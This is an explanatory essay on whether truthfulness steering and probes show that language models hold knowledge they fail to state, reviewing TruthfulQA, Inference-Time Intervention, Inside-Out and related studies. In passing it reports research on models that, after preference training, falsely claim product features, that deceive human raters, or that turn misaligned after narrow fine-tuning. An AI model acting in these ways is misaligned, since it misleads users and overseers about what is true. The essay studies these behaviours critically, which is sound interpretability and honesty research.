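# Does successful truthfulness steering prove that a language model already knew the answer?

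## What is truthfulness steering, and what is it said to prove?

Truthfulness steering is a method for getting a language model to give more true answers without retraining it. While the model produces an answer, software adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally. More of the answers come out true, even though the question and the model's weights (the parameters set by training) stay the same. Many researchers infer that the model had the knowledge all along and failed to express it. Whether that follows depends on what the vector does inside the model and on what "had the knowledge" means.

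### Layers, heads, activations and probes

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To produce a whole answer, software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

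A language model processes text through a stack of layers to predict the next word. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, small units that work in parallel and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "New Orleans", for example, a head can add information about "New" to the vector for "Orleans". The rest comes from an ordinary neural network that processes each token's vector separately. LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in early 2023, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token, and the term covers both the running total and the output of a single head. The model predicts the next word using only the last token's activation at the last layer, so anything that affects the prediction must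 affect that activation.

Researchers can read every activation exactly, but they can't interpret the raw numbers by eye. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property, such as the truth of a statement, from activations. They run labelled true and false statements through the model, record an activation for each (usually at the last token, the only one that has received information from the whole statement), and fit the classifier to the labels. The probe has no access to the text, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). If it classifies new statements correctly, then the activations contain something correlated with truth, at least on statements of that sort.

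### TruthfulQA

The best-known steering experiment takes its labelled statements from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers a model gives because its training on web text rewarded it for predicting what people write. For example, people write that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a model that imitates them well will repeat the superstition. To find such questions, they tested drafts on GPT-3, which was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and discarded the ones it consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions, and they added 380 similar ones without testing them first.

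The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. But the larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions in the same format, which suggests that their false answers may not come from ignorance alone.

TruthfulQA has two formats. In free generation, the model writes an answer, and a human or a second model fine-tuned to judge answers marks it as true or false and as informative or not. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as true. The informativeness mark is there so that a model can't do well just by abstaining. In multiple choice, the model writes nothing, and its score depends on how much probability it assigns to true reference answers compared with false ones.

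### Inference-Time Intervention, step by step

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, reorganised TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each with a label for true or false. They ran every pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. On four fifths of the pairs they trained one probe per head, of the form

$$p_\theta(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x \rangle)$$

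where $x$ is the head's activation, $\theta$ is a vector of learned weights, $\langle \theta, x \rangle$ is their inner product, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into a probability that the answer is true. The remaining fifth served as a test. Many heads did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3%.

Li and colleagues then ranked the model's 1,024 heads by probe accuracy and kept the top $K$, settling on $K = 48$.

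For each of these heads, they needed a direction in which to shift the activations. On LLaMA-7B, they compared the probe's own weights with the mean-difference direction, which is the vector from the average activation on false answers to the average activation on true answers. The probe weights raised the score for true and informative answers from 30.5% to 34.8%, and the mean-difference direction raised it to 42.3%. They therefore used the mean-difference direction for steering, and used the probes only to choose which heads to steer.

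The last step happens while the model answers. In each layer, head $h$ first computes its ordinary activation, the one that its probe was trained on:

$$x_h = \mathrm{Att}_h(P_h r)$$

The intervention then shifts this activation, and the layer adds the shifted results to the token's running vector:

$$x_h' = x_h + \alpha \sigma_h \theta_h \qquad\qquad r' = r + \sum_{h} Q_h x_h'$$

The symbols are these:

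- $r$ is the token's running vector as it enters the layer, and $r'$ is the vector after the heads have added to it (the formula leaves out the layer's other network).
- $h$ numbers the heads in the layer, and the sum runs over all of them.
- $P_h$ is a matrix that maps the running vector down to the smaller space in which head $h$ works, and $Q_h$ maps the head's output back up.
- $\mathrm{Att}_h$ is the attention operation, which brings in information from other tokens.
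- $\theta_h$ is now the mean-difference direction for that head. For heads outside the top $K$ it is zero.
- $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, so that the push is in proportion to how much the head normally varies.
- $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention, a single number that the researcher sets.

Without the term $\alpha \sigma_h \theta_h$, the model is unsteered. The term is added at every generated token. Li and colleagues chose $K$ and $\alpha$ by trial. As the steering gets stronger, the combined score for truth and informativeness rises and then falls. They settled on $\alpha = 15$, which shifts each chosen head by fifteen standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

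The added term is the same whether the question is about mirrors or Mozart, so it contains no information about the question. Li and colleagues show that one can write it permanently into the model's bias terms, the constants that each layer already adds.

Some of the changed answers look like the model recovering knowledge it already had. When asked what cold weather outside tells us about global warming, unsteered LLaMA-7B answered that global warming is not happening. With steering, it answered that the cold tells us nothing about global warming. The headline result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Steering raised its true-and-informative score (the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones) from 32.5% to 65.1%. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. Li and colleagues found the steering directions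 on one half of the questions and tested them on the other half, so the directions did not come from the labels of the test questions.

No one would now use these small 2023 models for their factual accuracy, but the result still matters because of the argument people based on it.

### From better answers to prior knowledge

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The unsteered model answers many questions falsely.
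2. With the steering vector added, the same model, with the same weights, answers many of those questions truly.
3. The vector is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the answers to particular questions.
4. The questions do not contain their answers either.
5. So the answers were in the model before anyone steered it, and steering only let them out.

Li and colleagues are more careful than this. They put "knows" in quotation marks, and in their abstract they conclude only that language models "may have an internal representation of the likelihood of something being true". They do not claim to understand mechanistically what the intervention does to the model's representations. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that their experiments suggest pretraining "endows a language model with a world model of real-world truths". Later readers have tended to remember this much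 stronger claim.

### Steer or retrain?

The inference has practical consequences when later training seems to have made a model less honest. A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then goes through preference training, which rewards the kinds of answer that human raters like. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8b as a shopping assistant before and after such training. When the assistant's own information showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the feature anyway in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to the options of a multiple-choice question, and found that its claims matched that estimate less closely after the training. They conclude that the model is less confused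 about the truth than "uncommitted to reporting it". However, the product facts were in the prompt, so the experiment shows a model ignoring information it was given. It is harder to show that facts stored in a model's weights survive the training.

If stored facts survive preference training but are missing from the model's answers, they are preserved knowledge, which the model had before both that training and steering. A steering vector might then be enough to repair the model. Steering takes little computation and is reversible. It also avoids a danger that Li and colleagues see in retraining on human approval, where a model can succeed by deceiving the rater. If training has instead altered what the model represents as true, steering has no accurate representation to draw on, and someone has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy.

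Both cases seem to occur. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to place false statements on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as various historical figures. The model played the parts almost perfectly, but falsehoods that those figures would have believed moved up the scale by only 0.05. With emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, falsehoods about historical evils moved by 0.28. The model also defended its false claims under challenge 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the role-playing models.

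In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried steering as a remedy for the second kind of damage. They extracted an honesty vector from the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a copy made misaligned by fine-tuning on risky financial data. They steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. The fine-tuning had lowered the model's score from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy, and steering raised it to 79.4%. Because this is far above the original score, the vector did more than undo the damage, and the result is weaker evidence of restored honesty than it first appears.

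Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning left the honesty direction in place. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction considerably. The probes from before and after had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The findings are compatible because they concern different directions at different layers, and a vector at that angle would still push partly in the right direction.

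Studies disagree about whether steering or fine-tuning improves honesty more. Herbster and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning did better, which they attribute to poor data for the steering vector and a poor choice of layer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that steering outperformed a lightweight fine-tune on MASK for two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, and recommends steering especially where retraining is impossible. But these comparisons rank methods by their effect on honesty scores, and a method could rank first without showing anything about which facts the model already knew.

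### Three things "already knew" could mean

Suppose a steered model answers that nothing in particular happens to people who smash mirrors. We could draw at least three conclusions about the unsteered model from this answer, and they require very different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model knows a fact if the fact is stored somewhere in its weights and some prompt or intervention could bring it out. Few researchers would be surprised that models know things in this sense. *From Storage to Access* (2026) treats factual question answering as mostly a problem of access, on the grounds that a model's greedy output (the answer it gives by always taking the likeliest token) is only a lower bound on what it encodes. Models answer paraphrases of the same question inconsistently, which is hard to explain if a wrong answer means the fact is absent. Storage is a low standard, which an encyclopedia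 also meets. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Levinstein and Herrmann quote, grants that a language model stores knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, and adds that nobody means it literally when they say that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was.

A stronger conclusion is discrimination, meaning that something in the model separates the true answer from the superstition when it is given both, which an encyclopedia cannot do. Researchers try to measure this with probes and multiple-choice scores, but both can succeed for the wrong reason if true and false answers differ in some other way, such as wording.

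The strongest conclusion is that the model in some sense believed the mirror superstition was false even while repeating it. Describing a model as "lying" or "hiding what it knows" requires something like this. So does saying that it "knew" the answer, in the ordinary sense of the word, if one accepts the textbook view in *Are language models rational?* (2024) that knowledge is belief that is true and especially well supported.

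Steering papers do not consistently distinguish between these. In a 2021 footnote, Lin and colleagues noted that interpretability research could not yet systematically determine whether a model really "knows" an answer it fails to give.

### What belief would require

Levinstein and Herrmann use a story to explain why an accurate probe is not enough to show what a language model believes. A man forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever his uncle predicts, because the uncle is always wrong. The nephew's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle buys shares based on his own bad predictions. A probe may similarly extract accurate information from a language model that the model itself never uses.

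The story leaves out a condition that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes explicit. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests for neural networks. For Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The third condition is there because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on the right. Their internal state carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so information alone cannot explain the mistake. *Representation in large language models*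 (2025) accepts close variants of the first two conditions but drops the third.

For belief in particular, Herrmann and Levinstein ask for four things, each a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: the representation should be right on matters where one would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rephrasing, so that a high value for "Paris is in France" comes with a low one for its negation.
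- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for cities, numbers and medicine.
- Use: the model should draw on it, in the way that agents draw on beliefs, when it settles what to output.

Steering bears most directly on use, because researchers change the model's activations and observe the effect on its output. Herrmann and Levinstein name this kind of intervention as the way to test for use, but the tests they have in mind involve more than asking a direct question. In one, the researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, then checks whether the model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella when asked what to take out in the rain. TruthfulQA has no tests like this. It also doesn't test coherence, since its questions mostly come in a single wording. Li and colleagues provide a little evidence of uniformity, because the vector from TruthfulQA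 also raised multiple-choice accuracy on two general trivia sets, from 46.6% to 51.3% and from 89.6% to 91.1%. The 2023 result is therefore only a start on one or two of these criteria.

Other accounts of belief look only at behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in saying that a language model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently outputs it or text consistent with it. This definition is awkward for the steering argument. Under it, a model that reliably says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck believes that, and a vector that changes the answer changes the belief rather than revealing a contrary one the model already held. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks whether attributing a belief to a model helps to predict its choices in one-off decision problems, and leaves open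 whether the model "really" has one.

Shanahan makes the more radical objection that a system that only predicts which words follow which has no beliefs at all. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system gets the reward. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about many things as a result. In their view, whether language models also track the truth is an empirical question, which is why an intervention like steering could be evidence.

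### Three rival readings

The scores that Li and colleagues report don't prove that the model already knew the answers, even if every score is accurate. The steering vector may add information, since researchers compute it from thousands of labelled answers and it may carry some of the information in those labels. It may instead change the model's style or willingness to answer, which would fit the description of steering as a "dispositional modulator" in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025). For example, steered LLaMA-7B stopped naming Bill Gates as a billionaire former mayor and replied "I have no comment", which counts as true. The vector may also exploit regularities in the benchmark, such as phrases that happen to be more common in the answers labelled true.

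## Does the gap between probing and generation show hidden knowledge?

The idea that steering releases knowledge began with a measurement that involved no steering. The best probe that Li and colleagues trained classified 83.3% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, while LLaMA-7B itself wrote true answers to only 31.6% of the questions. They used this difference, the generation-probing gap, to spell out what they meant by a model that "knows" an answer it does not give, and they designed their steering method to close it. (They put the gap at 40%, although subtracting these two figures gives more than 50 points.)

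If the gap is real, LLaMA-7B encoded many true answers that it never generated, and steering could have brought them out. But if the gap mostly reflects how researchers measured the two figures, any evidence of hidden knowledge has to come from the steering results themselves.

### Why subtracting the two figures misleads

The probe and the model had different tasks. The probe classified a supplied answer as true or false, so random guessing would be right half the time. TruthfulQA has on average 4.1 false and 3.2 true answers per question, so a probe that labelled every answer false would score about 56%. The model received only the question and had to produce an answer, and guessing would not reach 50% on that task. A student could score 83% on a true-or-false test and 32% on open questions about the same material without hiding any knowledge.

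It also matters whether accuracy is measured per answer or per question. A typical TruthfulQA question has about seven reference answers. A judge that classified each answer correctly 83.3% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all seven right on only 28% of such questions. The multiple-choice format is a slightly fairer comparison because the model doesn't have to come up with the answers. LLaMA-7B ranked a true answer first on 25.7% of multiple-choice questions, but that is accuracy per question, while the probe's accuracy is per answer.

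Two further details may inflate the probe's score. Li and colleagues picked it as the best of 1,024 using the same held-out answers they scored it on. This probably matters little, since a single probe trained on all the heads together reached 84.4%. More worryingly, they split the data at random by question-answer pair, so a probe could be trained on one wording of a true answer and tested on another.

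A fair comparison would give the activations and the outputs the same candidate answers and mark both in the same way.

### Ranking the same answers from inside and outside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made this comparison. They collected many answers to each question, some right and some wrong, and scored every answer both from the model's output probabilities and from its activations. They then checked how often each kind of score ranked right answers above wrong ones:

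$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

$q$ is the question, $S$ is the scoring method, and $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. The bracket equals 1 when the right answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. $K$ is the share of pairs that the method ranks correctly, averaged over different phrasings of the question. Random scoring would give a $K$ of about 0.5. A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 if the method ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

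On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score based on its activations gets a higher average $K$ than every score based on its outputs, by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can test every possible output-based score. Gekhman and colleagues tested three:

- The probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
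- The same probability adjusted for length, so that long answers don't lose merely for being long.
- P(True), for which they showed the model the question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and read off the probability of "correct" as against "incorrect".

The score from the inside came from a linear probe, which read an activation after the model had processed the question and the answer.

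One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. For Gemma-2-9B there were two right candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Gekhman and colleagues give these scores:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
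| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Gemma answers "BMW" about three-quarters of the time. Ranking answers by how likely Gemma is to generate them puts "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so only three of the eight pairs of right and wrong answers are ordered correctly. Adjusting for length gives a slightly worse result, because "BMW Group" then scores slightly higher than "Volvo". P(True) does better, but it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as correct. Only the probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

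The probe's individual scores are less impressive. The highest is 0.465, so using the probe as a true-or-false classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would have meant rejecting all six answers. "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". Random scores would rank the two right answers highest one time in fifteen, so the example illustrates the measure but isn't much evidence for hidden knowledge.

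### How large is the gap?

The evidence comes from about 1,700 questions put to three chat models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each question asks for someone's spouse, a product's maker, a musician's record label or a work's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because each has a single clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. A different language model compared these with the reference answer, and its labels agreed with human ones more than 99% of the time. For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so the researchers added it by hand.

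The probe beat all three output-based scores for every model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. This gap is relative, so a $K$ of 0.7 against 0.5 would count as 40%. The gap varied widely between models, from 57% for Gemma to only 14% for Llama.

A wide gap doesn't mean the knowledge is easy to use. When the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose to 23.7%, from 21.2% with greedy decoding. Gemma, which had the widest gap, gained only one percentage point.

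One reason is that for 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong, so there was no right answer to choose. Yet in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when the test also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

The paper's most striking result is that the probe sometimes ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A probe that had only learned which answers the model tends to give would have ranked such an unlikely answer near the bottom. The training examples could have taught the probe to rely on likelihood, because the true ones were the model's greedy answers and the false ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common. Luck may explain some of the cases, since a right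 answer with only three rivals would come first a quarter of the time at random.

### Producing an answer and checking one

P(True) was the best output-based score in every comparison, and Llama's gap is so small because of it. Llama's probe outperformed the other two output-based scores by a considerably larger margin.

Asking the model to check an answer helps because checking is easier than producing one. To write "Volvo Buses", Gemma has to rank that exact string above every other string, including "Volvo", which is also right. It also has to choose the first token before it has any of the answer to work with. When a researcher supplies the answer, the model can process all of it together with the question, and then only has to choose between two options. The probe also reads activations computed from the question and the full answer. So part of the apparent gap between the model's internal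 states and its output is a difference between producing an answer and checking one. People show the same difference when they immediately recognise a name they couldn't recall.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) argues that little of the gap remains once researchers use the outputs properly. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was given sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe did far better, with an AUROC of 0.964. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid item scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the output also carried information about validity, because the model's preference for "yes" tended to be stronger when the conclusion was valid.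 Ranking the conclusions by the strength of this preference gave an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or any training.

The model's mistake therefore came mostly from a badly placed threshold. Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by moving the threshold, a single number, and four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. With Qwen3-8B, the probe's lead over the output had shrunk to 0.008.

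Their result explains how a model can look ignorant when it isn't, but it doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, so saying "correct" too readily doesn't lower a model's $K$, and the probe still beat P(True). The tasks also differ. The logic puzzles contain all the information the model needs, whereas the question of who made the B58 requires it to recall a fact. The comparison does show that the size of a gap depends heavily on which output-based score researchers use as the baseline.

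### The same gap without probes

Researchers outside the companies can't read the activations of the leading commercial models, but there is evidence of a similar gap in them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. For example, the reverse of asking where Oasis played their first gig is asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

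GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, such models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Most models did worse on reverse questions when they had to write the answer, but none did noticeably worse on them in multiple choice.

Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly, so a merely inconsistent model would also show a gap. But the multiple-choice result, which doesn't rely on a trained probe, is hard to explain if the model lacks the reverse fact.

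Calderon and colleagues suggest that much of what others call hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that needs the right context to bring it out. Two other studies support this. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning lets a model correctly answer simple factual questions that it otherwise almost never gets right, even though these questions don't require step-by-step reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make rare correct answers reliable by rewarding the model when it produces one. This method requires the model to give the correct answer occasionally, so it would have almost nothing to reward in the *Inside-Out* cases where that answer never appeared in 1,000 samples.

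### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe might do well because of what it learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that identify parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A more complex probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about the activations, because it scored nearly as well on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent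 review, still presents it as a baseline for probes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random control tasks are too unlike language, since the best strategy for them is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. So control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

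When the test facts are new, a truth probe learning general features of right answers is a bigger danger than memorisation. Gekhman and colleagues removed from their linear probe's training data any question that appeared in the test, so the probe can't have memorised who made the B58. But it could still have learned, for example, that right answers tend to be more specific. In the Volvo example, a preference for specific answers would favour "Volvo Buses" over "Volvo", but it would also favour "BMW Group" over "BMW".

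A more serious problem is that the comparison favored the probe. The probe had 2,000 training questions of the same four types as the test questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. P(True) had no training, and its prompt contained no worked examples. Some of the 40% may therefore come from the probe's training. An output-based score with the same training would be a fairer comparison. Villuri and colleagues recommend judging a probe against what one can learn without access to activations, including from the text of the answer. In their experiments on written answers, ten simple text features predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

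### Recognising an error is not knowing the answer

Someone with no idea who wrote a particular novel can still be certain that Mozart did not. Similarly, a probe that rejects false statements may show that the model has some relevant information, but not that it has the answer. Gekhman and colleagues make this point, which is why they rank all the candidate answers to a question instead of classifying statements one by one.

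They also saw a subtler problem with training a probe on a model's own right and wrong answers. Most of the right answers will come from questions on which the model is well informed, and most of the wrong ones from questions on which it isn't. The probe may then learn to detect whether the model is well informed, which would give it a good score across many questions but wouldn't help it choose between "Volvo" and "BMW" as answers to the same question. So they trained only on questions that the model answered correctly, and took both a right and a wrong example from each question. They did not test whether this precaution made a difference.

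Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, show how much the problem can matter. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and sorted the wrong completions into two kinds:

- An associated error draws on something the model has learned about the subject. A model that completes the sentence with "Chicago" is using a real and strong link between Obama and Chicago, but it is the wrong link for this sentence.
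- An unassociated error has little to do with the subject. A model that knows nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland, simply because the sentence calls for a city.

Cheang and colleagues separated associated from unassociated errors by blocking the attention heads from carrying information out of the subject's tokens and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

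Probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers very well. For LLaMA, AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, depending on which activations or attention weights the probe read, but only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors. Two measures that don't use activations, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject on Wikipedia, scored 0.86 and 0.87 on unassociated errors but 0.49 and 0.48 on associated ones, which is no better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

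They also tried to teach LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on questions that led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. For associated errors, the figure was only 33%, which suggests that these errors share no internal feature for the model to learn from.

This result follows partly from how the errors were labelled. Cheang and colleagues picked out errors that resemble correct answers in one internal respect, then found that these are hard to tell from correct answers. They acknowledge this for attention, and report that other parts of the computation, such as the activations at the subject's own tokens, also look alike. A more important limitation here is that their analysis centres on the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, whereas the probes of Li and Gekhman use activations from after the model has processed the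 answer as well. Judging an answer may be easier than predicting whether one is about to be wrong.

Even with these reservations, the finding makes the original gap harder to interpret. Imitative falsehoods such as the mirror superstition look like associated errors, and if probes barely work on errors of this kind, it is unclear why one scored 83.3% on TruthfulQA. The probe may have benefited from seeing the whole answer, or it may have picked up something other than truth. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) makes the second possibility more plausible. It reports that when a model has the relevant knowledge, truthfulness signals depend mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer, but when it lacks the knowledge, they come from patterns in the answer itself. A probe can therefore have some success on facts the model doesn't know.

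### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Truth probes usually have two labels, true and false, which researchers assign according to the facts. For example, they would label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false. But a model that has never learned where Bissau is has no basis for calling the statement true or false, and a probe with two labels can't register this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) therefore added a third label, "neither", in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They made up names to create statements that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

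Researchers tested 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on true, false and made-up statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Common two-way probes, which classify statements as true or false, often confidently put the made-up ones in one of those two groups, even with an added procedure that let the probes withhold a verdict. Probes trained with all three labels did much better. A confident verdict from a two-way probe is therefore poor evidence that the model knows anything about the matter.

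However, the three-way probe's "neither" signal may only be detecting strange names. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the probability that models assign to the statements in the same three datasets, and the made-up statements scored lowest, below statements from fiction. The probe might therefore fail on a real city whose location the model never learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that their made-up statements need checking against more natural examples.

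They also found that the truth and falsehood directions are not opposites. Steering along the mean-difference direction therefore combines two separate moves, one towards truth and one away from falsehood, which may have different effects.

### What steering would have to add

Studies that don't use steering provide decent evidence that some models can distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than their written answers suggest. The best evidence for this comes from the ranking study, which covers three small models and four kinds of question. The evidence that models store facts they often fail to produce is stronger and extends to much larger models. None of this evidence tests for use, the last of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief. Gemma may compute something that separates Volvo from BMW but not use it when it answers.

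Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether their truth direction affects what the model writes by pushing activations along it just before the model completed a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in". The push changed the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random sequence of the same length, so the direction does affect the output. But a vector that favoured sensible endings in general would also pass this test. A fairer test would compare "Latvia" with a sensible but wrong ending, such as "Estonia".

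Better scores after steering don't prove that the model already knew the answers either, since other methods improve scores without directly editing the model's activations. Using only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions for each method, Li and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's true-and-informative score from 30.5% to 43.5% by steering, and to 49.5% by putting worked examples in the prompt.

On the hidden-knowledge account, steering releases what a probe detects, so it should help most on questions where the activations already rank the right answer first but the output does not, and help little where the activations rank the answers no better than chance. Rival accounts don't obviously make the same prediction. To test it, researchers would have to measure $K$ for each question before steering and then see which answers change. They would also need to show that the vector acts on the same information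 that the probe reads, because the best direction for probing is not the best one for steering.

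## What do random-direction controls rule out?

A steering vector might raise a model's score without acting on what the probe detects, or on anything to do with truth. Perhaps almost any disturbance would have helped. This is plausible on TruthfulQA, because LLaMA-7B answers about two thirds of the questions falsely. A disturbance that changed the model's usual answers regardless of their truth would change about twice as many false answers as true ones, and some of the new answers would be true by luck.

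Researchers test for this with a random-direction control, in which they replace the steering vector with a random vector of comparable strength and measure how much of the improvement remains. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as comparable strength.

### The comparison on LLaMA-7B

Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B along four kinds of direction. They searched separately for the strength that worked best for each kind.

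| Direction | Strength (α) | True and informative | True | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Unsupervised truth direction | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

The side effect is how much steering changes the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary web text, measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Contrast-consistent search finds the unsupervised direction by separating the true answer in each pair from the false one without using labels. Li and colleagues used labels only to decide which way the direction pointed.

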